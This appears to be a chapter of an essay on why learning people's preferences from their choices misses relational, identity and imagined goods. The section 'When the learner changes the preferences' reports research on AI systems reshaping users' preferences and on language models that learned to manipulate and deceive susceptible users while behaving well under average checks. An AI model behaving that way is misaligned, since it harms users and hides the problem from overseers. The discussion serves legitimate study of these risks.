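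Preference learning has trouble with these relationships because ordinary records contain mostly the indirect kind of trade. Nadia has dinner with Tom on Thursdays, and her employer sometimes offers her overtime that evening. If she takes the overtime half the time when it pays 80 dollars, the noisy-choice model gives the dinner and the 80 dollars the same score. That score may predict her Thursdays very well, but a system that cancelled the dinner and put 80 dollars in her account would be wrong about what she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* attributes to David Wiggins a definition that fits this case, which is that two values are incommensurable if there is no general way in which they trade off across all situations. The rate at which Nadia gives up dinner for overtime pay doesn't apply when someone offers her money just to miss the dinner.

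In reply to Raz, Chang finds it hard to see how believing that Eve is worth more than a dollar could disqualify anyone from being her friend. Chang also argues that incomparability is symmetric. If friendship can't be compared with money, then money can't be compared with friendship, so believing that they are incomparable can't express a higher regard for one of them.

Raz described a ranking of preferences that would lead someone to refuse to trade friendship for money or money for friendship. The person most wants to avoid an outright exchange of one for the other. After that she wants friendship, and then money. Raz admitted that this ranking fits the choices but denied that it captures how people really value their friends.

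A small change to the ranking also accounts for people who move away. Let avoiding a naked exchange be worth 4 points, having Eve nearby 2, and a large sum of money 3:

| | Leave things as they are | Make the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Has Eve, and somebody offers the money to end the friendship | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 |
| Has the money, and somebody offers a friend like Eve for it | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
| Has Eve, and a distant employer offers the money as salary | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

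She won't buy or sell a friend, but she will take the job. An ordinary utility function can therefore produce the pattern Raz pointed to, as long as the description of each option includes how the exchange comes about. Raz and Chang disagree about whether the function also captures the attitude behind the pattern.

With these numbers, a cash offer worth more than 6 points would still end the friendship. Chang thinks a close friendship can be "emphatically" better than a sum of money, meaning that it would stay better however much money anyone added. A utility function can express this too if the value of money levels off. If Eve is worth 10 points and no fortune is worth more than 9, no offer is high enough. Chang doesn't extend this to every friendship. She thinks a million dollars is clearly better than a forced and slightly uncomfortable acquaintance with the local butcher, which counts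 as a friendship of a sort.

### Status and weight

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, reached Raz's conclusion with a different argument. On her account, as Chang presents it, for something to be good is for it to be rational to take some favourable attitude towards it, and the right attitudes differ in kind. Filial love is a right attitude to take towards a mother, and friendship towards a friend. Someone who has to choose between helping her mother and helping a friend asks what she owes to each, rather than which of them contains more value. Anderson wrote that intrinsic values give goods "a status, not a weight". She also held that if comparing the overall worth of two goods has no practical point, there is no truth about which is better.

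Chang replies that we can compare two things without a common unit or a plan to maximize anything. A friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum, even though no unit measures both. Anderson's argument therefore counts against measuring the value of friendship in a common unit, but not against ranking friendship above or below other things.

The methods of preference learning differ on this point. Afriat's utility function only has to put baskets in the right order. Its numbers don't need to measure anything, so Chang's reply is enough to defend it. In the noisy-choice model, the gaps between scores matter too, so the model has to put dinner with Tom, overtime pay and everything else Nadia chooses on one scale. Anderson's complaint therefore has more force against a reward model than against the textbook utility function.

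### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have tested whether people respond to such trades as Raz expected. Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a monetary value on their children or on acts of friendship find the question itself morally offensive. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) started from Raz's idea in their experiments for *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They asked students from campus political groups for their reactions to two kinds of deal. Some were routine, such as paying a cleaner or buying a house. Others put a price on things Americans can't legally sell, such as votes, organs for transplant and the right to adopt an orphan. On an index built from seven-point scales, outrage averaged 4.48 for the forbidden deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged by the forbidden deals, but libertarians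 hardly minded them.

In a second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny, or spend it on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver to give to one of two dying boys. Participants also read either that Robert had found the decision easy and made it quickly, or that he had agonized over it.

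When Robert had to choose which of two boys would get a liver, people were less outraged if he took his time (an average of 3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). When he had to choose between Johnny and the money, the effect reversed. Average outrage was lowest, at 1.51, if he saved Johnny quickly, but it was 3.43 if he saved Johnny after long thought, even though the outcome was the same.

A record of Robert's decisions would show the same transplant in both cases. People objected to his weighing the boy against the money, which choice data normally don't capture. Recording decision times would help a little, but a learner would also need to know which kind of trade was involved, because people disapproved of hesitation in one kind and approved of it in the other. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, propose that sacred values can make decisions easier,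 because people who hold them refuse to consider the trade at all. A learner that treated a fast answer as a sign of a large difference in scores would probably get the direction of such a preference right but miss that the person had not compared the options.

Tetlock and colleagues explain the outrage with Alan Fiske's theory that people run their relationships on four patterns: sharing, authority, equality and market prices. A trade becomes taboo when somebody applies market prices to a relationship that follows another pattern. Caring for children falls under sharing, for example, and voting under equality. An option can therefore be acceptable between a customer and a shop but insulting between friends, even if its costs and benefits are the same. This is one attraction of proposals that AI systems should learn the norms of social roles.

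These experiments provide only indirect support for Raz. The trades involved organs, votes and a child's life, but none involved selling a friend. Participants also reported attitudes to hypothetical cases, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that people's actual choices may contradict what they proclaim about sacred values. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a forbidden trade if someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) argues that deference to sacred values has to fall as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every cause. So the refusals are sensitive to wording and probably to the stakes. This fits Chang's picture, in which people do compare, better than it fits a belief that comparison is impossible.

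Money can nevertheless make an offer worse. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of a hypothetical deal over Iran's nuclear programme. Participants who regarded the programme as sacred supported the deal less, and were angrier about it, when it included a $40 billion payment to Iran. Preferring the same deal with less money breaks Afriat's rule that more is better. Someone has to specify that the learner should treat "the deal" and "the deal with a payment" as different options.

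Asking about prices can also change what people do next. In the students' experiment, some participants could volunteer for a campaign against selling adoption rights before they read the list of forbidden deals, and others only afterwards. Among liberals and conservatives, enthusiasm averaged about 4.4 out of 7 in the first group and about 5.6 in the second. The researchers thought people felt tainted by the idea of such trades and wanted to make up for it, though they accept that the list may just have made the threat seem more real. Either way, a system that asked Nadia how much she'd want for skipping Tom's birthday might influence what it was trying to measure. She might also refuse to answer, an option the contractors who compared robot videos had, and researchers who dropped her refusal from the data would lose their best evidence about the friendship.

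### What a gift is worth

Economists have tried to put a monetary value on gifts between friends and relatives. *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (Waldfogel, 1993) starts from the textbook result that nobody can spend 40 dollars on you better than you can. If your aunt pays 40 dollars for a sweater that you would have bought for no more than 25, the gift wastes 15 dollars of value, which economists call a deadweight loss.

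Waldfogel surveyed Yale undergraduates about the presents they had received in 1992. In the first survey, 86 students estimated that other people had spent an average of $438 on their gifts, and said they would have been willing to pay $313 for them. A second survey asked how much cash would be as good as each gift, a question that tends to produce higher figures. The 58 students who answered it put the cost of their gifts at $509 and the value at $462. Waldfogel concluded from the two surveys that giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of holiday gifts, or between $4 billion and $13 billion of American spending that year.

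Both surveys told students to leave out the sentimental value of the gifts. Waldfogel wanted to know how well givers match the recipient's tastes, and the results make sense as an answer to that question:

| Giver | Value of non-cash gifts as a share of their price | Gifts that were cash or certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 98.8% | 6% |
| Partner | 91.7% | 0% |
| Parent | 86.5% | 10% |
| Sibling | 86.2% | 6% |
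| Aunt or uncle | 64.4% | 14% |
| Grandparent | 62.9% | 42% |

The figure for partners comes from only eight gifts, and two gifts that students valued at more than three times their price raise the figure for friends. People who know the recipient well choose better presents, and grandparents, whose presents suit recipients least, are the most likely to give cash. Waldfogel allowed that a giver who knows the recipient's tastes better than the recipient does could even create value.

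But measuring gifts by this loss leaves out most of the reason people give them. In *Waldfogel's unwanted gift*, Kay (2000) objected that people don't value a gift simply by what it cost. PBS's *The Economic Waste of Christmas Giving* reports that many prominent economists disagreed with Waldfogel when the University of Chicago surveyed them. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Psychology of Holiday Gift Giving* describes a paper by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Ilana Ritov, who argue that the sentimental gains are larger than the material losses.

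Waldfogel's estimates also leave out the giver's enjoyment, as he acknowledged. He suggested that one could read the losses as a measure of how much givers enjoy giving. The average non-cash gift from an aunt or uncle cost about 65 dollars and was worth about 41 to the student. If the givers knew this, and cared about the student's gain as much as their own, then choosing a present must have been worth at least 24 dollars more to them than giving cash. But they may have misjudged how much the student would value the gift. Their purchases don't show which, because, as with Sam's spoonful of wasabi, a choice depends on what the person believes as well as what they want.

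A shopping assistant that learned only from what people buy for themselves would leave out sentimental value, as Waldfogel did, even if nobody had decided to exclude it, because its descriptions of the options would include the sweater but not the aunt who gave it. Adding a fixed bonus for sentiment wouldn't fix this, since sentimental value depends on who gave the gift and how they chose it. The assistant could probably help the aunt find a sweater that her nephew would value at much closer to 40 dollars. But if he learned that she had approved the first suggestion without looking at it, he might value the gift less even though he liked the sweater more.

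### An app that its users would rather nobody had

Some of what people want from each other affects choices that don't seem to be about relationships, such as whether to keep a social media account. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students, mostly in separate experiments on TikTok and Instagram.

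Economists usually value a free product by asking how much people would want in exchange for giving it up. The answer depends on what giving it up would be like, and a student who leaves TikTok alone still lives among people who use it. The researchers therefore valued four weeks of the app in three steps:

1. Each user considered a series of payments for deactivating her own account while everyone else at her university kept theirs.
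2. She considered payments again, on the assumption that the researchers had asked all participating students at her university to deactivate for money.
3. She chose between two outcomes for all participating students, herself included: everybody deactivates, or nobody does. Further questions established how much money she would accept, or give up, to get the outcome she preferred.

In the first two steps, a randomly drawn payment discouraged exaggeration, as in the YMCA experiment. In the third, the researchers said they would pick one student to decide for everyone and pay the others exactly what they required. This was meant to keep concern for the others' losses from affecting that student's answer.

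| Average value to users | Leaving alone | Leaving after others have been asked to | Everybody leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | −$24 |
| Instagram | $47 | $37 | −$6 |

A TikTok user wanted 55 dollars to leave by herself, but would have given up 24 dollars to have everybody leave. There is nothing inconsistent about this. Let $u(1,X)$ be what the app is worth to a user when a share *X* of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ what life is like for a non-user at the same time. The researchers set $u(0,0)$, a world without the app, to zero. Since TikTok costs nothing,

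$$\underbrace{u(1,X)-u(0,X)}_{\text{individual surplus}} \;=\; \underbrace{u(1,X)}_{\text{market surplus}} \;-\; \underbrace{u(0,X)}_{\text{utility of a non-user}}$$

The first step measures the left side and the third measures $u(1,X)$. With the TikTok averages, 55 = −24 − $u(0,X)$, so $u(0,X)$, the value of being the one person left out, is about minus 79 dollars. For Instagram, the same subtraction gives minus 53 dollars. Economists normally assume that $u(0,X)$ is zero.

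The second step fills in the remaining case. If we treat the mass deactivation as though everybody else had left, the average TikTok user's position looks like this:

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | +$39 |
| She doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

A student is better off using TikTok by 55 dollars if the others use it and by 39 dollars if they don't. But if everybody uses it, each student ends up at minus 24 dollars, instead of the zero they would have if they all quit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A record of the students' own choices would show nearly all of them keeping the app, and 92 percent of the TikTok users wanted payment to leave alone. A preference learner would take the 55 dollars as the value of TikTok to them.

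More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. As long as her friends are on TikTok, their presence lowers the value of both of her options, and the part of the loss common to both cancels when they are compared, like Norma's *W*. The third step avoids this by offering a choice in which other people's behaviour changes too. This wouldn't have helped Norma, whose guilt came from having a choice at all, but the students' loss comes from what their friends are doing, which an experimenter can at least offer to change.

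### How far to trust the result

Participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the third step, before money was involved, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users chose to have everybody deactivate. The median Instagram user still valued the app's existence at 10 dollars. Among students who didn't use the apps, 83 percent wanted everybody off TikTok and 56 percent wanted everybody off Instagram. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy summary by the same researchers, puts the average for TikTok at minus 43 dollars with these non-users included.

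Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps to check whether people would pay to ban anything digital when asked this way. People would not, since the value of maps stayed large and positive even in the third step. It did fall, though significantly less than for Instagram, so some of the drop for social media may also come from dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones.

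The students were also self-selected, since only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join a study in which they might have to deactivate. Those who refused probably like the apps more. When the researchers asked Instagram users whether they would prefer a world without it, 57 percent of those willing to join said yes, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. The second figure is still high, but minus 24 and minus 6 dollars can't be taken as averages for students in general. When TikTok users were asked the same hypothetical question, 33 percent preferred a world without TikTok, a much lower figure than in the choice with money attached.

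Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. The researchers said they would carry it out at a university if they recruited two thirds of its students. They never came close, so no mass deactivation took place, and they concede that their instructions may be close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment estimated the chance of a mass deactivation at 45 percent on average, and the answers of those who thought it more likely were no less negative. The three steps also used different scales, since only the third allowed negative values. As a check, the researchers assumed that everyone who wanted no payment to leave by themselves would actually have paid 210 dollars to do so. The average value of keeping one's own account was still 38 dollars for TikTok and 19 for Instagram.

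I would be more cautious about what the minus 79 dollars consists of.

The measure averages over everything that being left out involves. Among users who would have preferred the app not to exist, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok said they stayed for fear of missing out. But a third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, and 31 percent mentioned entertainment. When the researchers asked how it would feel to be the only one to leave, about a third in each group said they'd be indifferent. A student might dread losing touch with three close friends, looking out of date in front of people she hardly knows, or missing news of parties. Any of these fears would lead her to give the same answers, though only the first clearly involves a relational good.

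### Acting on what the students want

An assistant that knew all this about one student could do little with it alone. If it took her off TikTok while her friends stayed, she would lose something she values at 55 dollars, so a system that serves only her should follow her choices. But adding up many students' choices does not show that TikTok makes them better off.

The same mistake can also make a harmful feature look like an improvement. Imagine a new feature that makes life 20 dollars worse for people without the app and no better for people with it. The value of being left out falls to minus 99 dollars, and users want 75 dollars to leave instead of 55. By the usual measure the app has improved, and a company that ranks its feed by engagement would see nothing wrong. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark messages from other phones on an iPhone as a possible real case.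 In their policy summary, they single out features like this for regulation and also discuss taxes, restrictions for children and voluntary schemes for users to leave together.

A voluntary scheme would have to hold people to their promise to leave, because the average student would gain 39 dollars by going back once everybody else had left. A system could help friends commit jointly, but it would need to ask whether they want to leave together, since their separate choices don't show this. It would also need a way to treat those who disagree. In the experiment, one student could decide for a whole campus because the researchers promised to pay everybody else their price. Without those payments, switching off Instagram to please the 46 percent would take it away from a majority who wanted to keep it.

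## Identity and acting as a certain kind of person

Some students would delete TikTok even if all their friends stayed, because they don't want to be someone who spends every evening scrolling. This identity motive can be hard to distinguish from wanting others to think well of them, since people usually act where others can see them.

Identity is easier to distinguish from a wish to impress others when somebody is alone. Yusuf, a Muslim on a business trip, gets back to his hotel after midnight, and the only food in his room is a ham sandwich. Nobody he knows would learn if he ate it, but he goes to bed hungry. Elena, who gave to the hospital to impress her colleagues, would have had no reason to leave the sandwich. Privacy doesn't rule out every other explanation, because Yusuf may find ham disgusting or expect God to punish him. His motive is identity if he leaves the sandwich because he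 thinks of himself as an observant Muslim, and observant Muslims don't eat pork.

### Identity in a utility function

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, proposed that a person's utility depends on her self-image as well as on what she and others do:

$$U_j = U_j(a_j,\, a_{-j},\, I_j), \qquad I_j = I_j(a_j,\, a_{-j};\; c_j,\, \varepsilon_j,\, P)$$

Here $a_j$ is what person *j* does, $a_{-j}$ is what everybody else does, and $I_j$ is her identity, or self-image. Her identity depends on the social categories she assigns herself and others to ($c_j$), on her own characteristics ($\varepsilon_j$), and on prescriptions ($P$) for how people in each category should look and behave. Yusuf's category is "observant Muslim", and one of its prescriptions is not to eat pork, so eating the sandwich would lower his $I$. Akerlof and Kranton avoided the word "norms" because economists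 often assume that people obey norms for fear of punishment. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, people follow prescriptions mostly to maintain their self-image.

The second formula includes other people's actions because they too can threaten a person's identity. Suppose that in some town, people think of truck driving as men's work and nursing as women's. A man gets 5 points from doing the job he likes and 0 from the other one. If he becomes a nurse, he loses some of his sense of being a man, and his friend, whose own identity is threatened, loses 3 points. The friend can regain those 3 points by mocking him, but he loses 1 point by doing so and the nurse loses 4. Everyone knows the friend will mock him, since the friend gains 2 points overall.

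| | Driving a truck | Nursing, with mockery | Nursing, without mockery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam likes driving and would lose 2 points of identity as a nurse | 5 | −6 | −2 |
| Marco likes nursing and would lose 2 points of identity | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Noah likes nursing and would lose 6 points of identity | 0 | −5 | −1 |

All three men drive trucks, so a learner with their employment records would infer the same preference for each of them. If the fine for mockery were large enough, Marco would become a nurse, which would reveal that he is different. Liam and Noah would both still drive trucks, although Noah would love nursing if he didn't think of it as women's work.

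Critics complain that a formula like this can explain anything. An economist can say that a woman climbs a freezing mountain because she sees herself as a mountaineer, or stays at home because she sees herself as sensible. Akerlof and Kranton apply the idea to tattoos, mountaineering, alumni gifts to universities and much else. Some of their evidence also fits other motives. In their telephone survey of 70 households, 84 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that a male carpenter harassed a new female colleague because he felt less masculine when a woman did the same job. But 80 percent thought the same about a different explanation, that he feared his coworkers would tease him if he didn't harass her, which is closer to a concern for esteem.

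As with models of fairness, the remedy is for researchers to specify in advance the categories, the prescriptions and what would make people follow them more closely.

### Food and identity in India

Atkin, Colson-Sihra and Shayo (2021), in *How Do We Choose Our Identity?*, did this with food purchases in India, where religious rules about food are old and well documented. Beef is taboo for Hindus, and pork and alcohol are taboo for Muslims. Upper-caste Hindus are also expected to avoid alcohol and all meat. Christians have none of these taboos. Keeping to a group's food can be costly. Atkin (2013), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, found that people who had moved between Indian states got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than people who hadn't.

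In the model, each household belongs to a religious group and an ethnic group, and identifies with whichever gives it more utility. A group is more attractive if it has high status, if something has drawn attention to the household's membership, or if the group's usual food is cheap. Once a household identifies with a group, it loses utility by eating differently from that group.

Suppose Imran, a Muslim in Kerala, thinks of himself mainly as a Keralite and eats as his neighbours do, including some pork and beer. This way of life is worth 10 points a week to him, and living as an observant Muslim would be worth 8. If the price of pork rises and his current way of life loses 3 points, he switches to living as an observant Muslim and gives up beer too, even though its price hasn't changed. A learner trained only on prices and purchases might infer that people want less beer when they eat less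 pork, and wrongly predict that his Christian neighbour will also drink less.

Atkin and colleagues looked for this pattern in about 350,000 household surveys from 1987 to 2000. When the prices of other taboo foods rose by 10 percent, households became 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to abstain from a taboo food, relative to foods that weren't taboo for them. The lowest estimate comes from the most cautious comparison, which tracks the same religious group in the same district over time, and is barely distinguishable from zero.

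The effect of violence was clearer. Riots between Hindus and Muslims should make people more conscious of their religion. In districts that had a riot in the quarter of the survey or the two quarters before it, abstention from taboo foods rose by 6 points relative to other foods. In the 1993–94 data, Muslims also ate more beef around the time of a riot, and Hindus from the scheduled castes, at the bottom of the caste system, ate more pork. Beef plays little part in most regional diets, so a Muslim who moves from the regional pattern towards the religious one will eat more of it. Stricter observance wouldn't explain the increase, since Islam doesn't require anybody to eat beef.

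Ethnic identity separately affected what people ate. In November 2000, after a decade of campaigning, the mainly rice-eating regions of Chhattisgarh and Jharkhand split from states where people ate more wheat. Between 1987 and 2000, the local staple's share of cereal spending on each side of the future borders rose by about 7 percentage points, from 52 percent. The researchers measured a group's status by the earnings in its typical occupations. A 20 percent rise in these earnings made members of a religious group 1.1 percentage points more likely to abstain from its taboo foods, relative to other foods.

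They then estimated all three influences together, using 124 foods. The change in $P_r$, the share of households that identify with their religion rather than their ethnic group, is roughly

$$\Delta P_r \approx -0.62\,\Delta(\text{cost}_r - \text{cost}_s) + 0.23\,\Delta(\text{status}_r - \text{status}_s) + 0.11\,\Delta\text{conflict}$$

where *r* stands for religion, *s* for ethnicity, and cost and status are in logarithms. If a religious group's usual food becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to the ethnic group's, about 6 percent of households switch to their ethnic identity. A 10 percent rise in relative status moves about 2 percent of households the other way, and a recent riot moves 11 percent. But riots are rare and their effect fades within nine months, so price and status changes mattered more over the whole period. In an early version of the paper, Atkin and colleagues wrote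 that economic costs seemed to play "a dominant role", but they later settled for "an important role".

These estimates assume that a group's average diet is its norm, and that the state a household lived in is a reasonable proxy for its ethnicity. Reading the results as shares of households also requires assuming that households' unexplained leanings towards one identity or the other are evenly spread. Stronger religious feeling might cause riots as well as result from them. Leaving out riots over animal slaughter, politics or economic interests changed the estimated effect on abstention from 6 points to 6.6, which makes it less likely that religious feeling caused the riots but doesn't rule it out.

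The study also can't establish that people had Yusuf's motive. Someone who eats as her group does may get jobs or customers from it, and Atkin and colleagues say they can't clearly separate such benefits from psychological ones. Riots had a larger effect among households that had served no meals to guests, so people weren't just adjusting their menus for visitors. Voting provides another check because it is private. Where the share of households identifying with their religion rose by 10 points, the vote for religious parties rose by 4 points relative to ethnic ones. But these changes in identity accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in votes.

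An identity model can make predictions that choice data could disprove. Atkin and colleagues could test such predictions because they started with rules from scripture and regional cooking. A learner with only the purchase data would have had to guess which foods belonged together and why.

### What does a person like me do?

*akerlof and kranton on identity* (2012), a post on the blog Understanding Society, raises a different objection. It accepts that identities and normative commitments affect what people do, but says that adding "utilities" for identity to a larger utility function does not adequately explain how.

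James March, who studied how organizations make decisions, offered an alternative, which he developed with the political scientist Johan Olsen. It distinguishes two ways of deciding. Under a *logic of consequences*, a person asks what her options are, what each would lead to and how much she would like the results. Under a *logic of appropriateness*, she asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what a person like her does in that situation. Yusuf may have seen that the sandwich was ham and gone to bed without ever asking himself how bad he would feel after eating it.

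A utility function can represent his rule by giving 1 to whatever the rule prescribes and 0 to everything else. This works for any rule that always picks out one option, provided the option's description includes the features the rule depends on. But because a learner doesn't start with the rule, it has to infer scores from a few choices and apply them to new ones, where the two logics can lead to different choices.

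Suppose Yusuf gets lost in the mountains, and after several days the ham sandwich is the only food he can find. He eats it. A learner might assign a penalty of 50 points to eating pork and 1,000 to starving. But Islamic law permits pork to someone who would otherwise starve, so on March's account Yusuf has done what an observant Muslim does in that situation, and his identity hasn't suffered at all. Both explanations fit everything he has eaten. But if he asked an assistant whether he should feel bad about eating the sandwich, the 50-point penalty would wrongly imply that he should. The learner could remove the penalty when he is starving, but it would first need information about the exception.

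Prices provide some evidence about which logic people use. In the Indian data, a 10 percent rise in a food's price made households about 0.2 percentage points more likely to abstain from it if it wasn't taboo, but only about 0.04 points more likely if it was. We would expect this if people follow taboos without weighing costs, but few households bought taboo foods in the first place, so a price rise couldn't have changed much. The cost of a group's whole diet, however, did affect whether people identified with the group. People may therefore ignore prices when following a particular rule, even though prices influence whether they become the kind of person who follows it.

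March could reply that households need not have weighed one identity against another. If regional food gets expensive, a household cooks less of it and may gradually come to think of itself as less Keralite. Atkin and colleagues model the household as choosing the identity with the higher utility, but their model would fit this gradual change equally well.

### Choices that change the chooser

The Indian model also puts both identities on one scale, which assumes that each household can compare them from a neutral standpoint. Using that scale, Atkin and colleagues estimate that the ability to switch identities is worth more than 3 percent of income for some groups. But a woman who has become devout may think her old life was a waste, while her former self would have been appalled by the new one, and the scores the two would give these lives need not be in the same unit.

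The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices don't allow people to compare the outcomes beforehand. Her best-known example is having a first child. People like to make this decision by imagining life with and without one. According to Paul, they can't know what having a child of their own is like until they have one, so they can't give that outcome a value in advance. The experience may also change what they care about most. A woman who now puts her career first may put her child first afterwards, and be glad that she does.

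Someone deciding whether to have a child could ask parents. If most people like her are happy with their decision, she has some evidence that she would be too, even if she can't imagine it. A learner with data on thousands of parents could make this forecast better than she could. Paul objects that relying on it would mean setting aside her own view of what her life should be like. The parents are also rating their lives with the preferences that parenthood gave them. Their answers are evidence that she would approve afterwards, but she still has to decide how much that approval should count now. Paul suggests that people might choose for the sake of discovering what they would become. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), instead proposes a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. This gives an answer once the weights are set, but a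 record of choices doesn't supply them.

People can also disapprove of preferences they currently have. In a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Harry Frankfurt describes three addicts who take the same drug. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act. Another is happy to have the craving and would want it back if it faded. The third acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which it is. Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires *second-order*, and thinks caring which desires one acts on is essential to being a person.

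Many identity motives involve wanting to do something but not wanting to be the kind of person who does it. A student who deletes TikTok, for example, may want to watch it as much as anybody. While she still has the app, her viewing record may look just like that of a student who loves it, and a system that learned from their viewing would show both of them more videos. The system would do better if it also had data on meta-choices, such as whether she had installed an app that blocks TikTok after ten at night. But this data could also mislead it, because she may have installed the blocker only because her mother asked her to.

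### When the learner changes the preferences

An AI system that learns what people want can also influence what they want, perhaps without anyone intending it to. Advertisers have long tried to influence what people want. Akerlof and Kranton cite Marlboro advertisements that promoted an image of the ideal man and the right cigarette for him to smoke.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If she still wishes she didn't want burgers, Frankfurt's distinction favours her first instruction. But suppose the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and found that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat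 well. Alice now eats burgers without guilt and sincerely approves of how it treated her. Her second-order desires have changed along with her first-order ones, so they can't settle whether the assistant did right.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. They let $\theta$ stand for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and allow the system's actions to change it. Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same action can be good according to one and bad according to another. A designer then has to decide which of them scores each step. Two of the options are

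$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time *t* and $a_t$ is what the system does. The first uses the person's state of mind at each moment, and the second always uses the one she started with.

Their simplest example is Bob, to whom a system can show conspiracy theories. He begins by disliking them, at a cost of 100 points each time. Once he has seen one he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and each further one is worth plus 100. If showing him nothing counts as zero, ten rounds come out like this:

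| | Scored by Bob as he is at the time | Scored by Bob as he began | Scored by Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories every time | −100 + 900 = 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximizes real-time reward will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans for more than two rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they are rewarded for clicks and people click on what they like at the time. Planning over a shorter period weakens the incentive to change Bob in this way, but can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

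Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the system learns his reward function, it will keep showing them to him permanently. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and argue that it can happen when developers train a reward model once and then optimize it. For example, a therapy chatbot that learned what a patient approved of at his first session might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

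The numbers don't establish that Bob's original preferences are the real ones. They would be the same for a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and most people would think his teacher had helped him. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence in their example can look desirable if one changes the story but not the mathematics. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it prevents the system from doing anything in many settings.

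Later experiments suggest that the danger can arise in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models could learn to identify them and behave well with everybody else, so a check on average behaviour might miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't measure how many real people would respond that way.

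### Which self to serve

Alice's current preferences clearly matter, because she has to live with the assistant now. But if the assistant produced those preferences, her approval is weak evidence that it served her well, since any sufficiently persuasive system could obtain it. In that case, her earlier instruction has more weight, because she gave it before the assistant had influenced her. It has less weight if she changed her mind for her own reasons, such as a doctor telling her that an occasional burger would do no harm. A learner therefore needs a record of how her preferences changed, including its own influence on them, as well as what they are now.

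That helps with Alice, but not with a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets started, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If it did, he would find that he hated the life. He wants the influence now but would regret it later, whereas Bob would resist it now and approve later. The assistant would either make the man miserable by following his present preferences or deny him what he most wants by following his future ones.

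Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whether someone's preferences before or after a change should count. For example, if a man wanted to quit his job to become a poet, a friend might warn him that he would probably hate the life, suggest that he first take a summer off to write, and help him with his first collection if he still wanted to go ahead.

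## Goods that exist only in imagination or belief

The man who wanted to be a poet would have hated the life, but he may have enjoyed picturing it for years. The picture was an imagined good, and he could value it without becoming a poet. Some imagined goods are experiences people look forward to, such as a holiday in August. Others are beliefs and stories people enjoy for their own sake, such as a daydream about being rich. People also want some things they will never encounter to exist, such as whales in a distant ocean.

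A learner can make two mistakes about these goods. If someone buys an object for the image that comes with it, the learner may attribute the image's value to the object, and then supply the object in a way that spoils the image. The learner may also conclude that a person doesn't care about something because she has never faced a choice that would affect it.

### Looking forward to things

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now for a kiss from a movie star of their choice, either immediately or after a delay. On average, they would pay 1.30 times as much for a kiss in three hours as for an immediate one, 1.59 times as much for one the next day and 1.78 times as much for one in three days. They would also pay more for a kiss in a year than for an immediate one, but less for a kiss in ten years.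 They would pay more to avoid an electric shock in one or ten years than to avoid an immediate one. But their answers about money fit economists' usual assumption that people want good things sooner and bad things later, since they would pay less to gain money or avoid losing it when the gain or loss was farther off.

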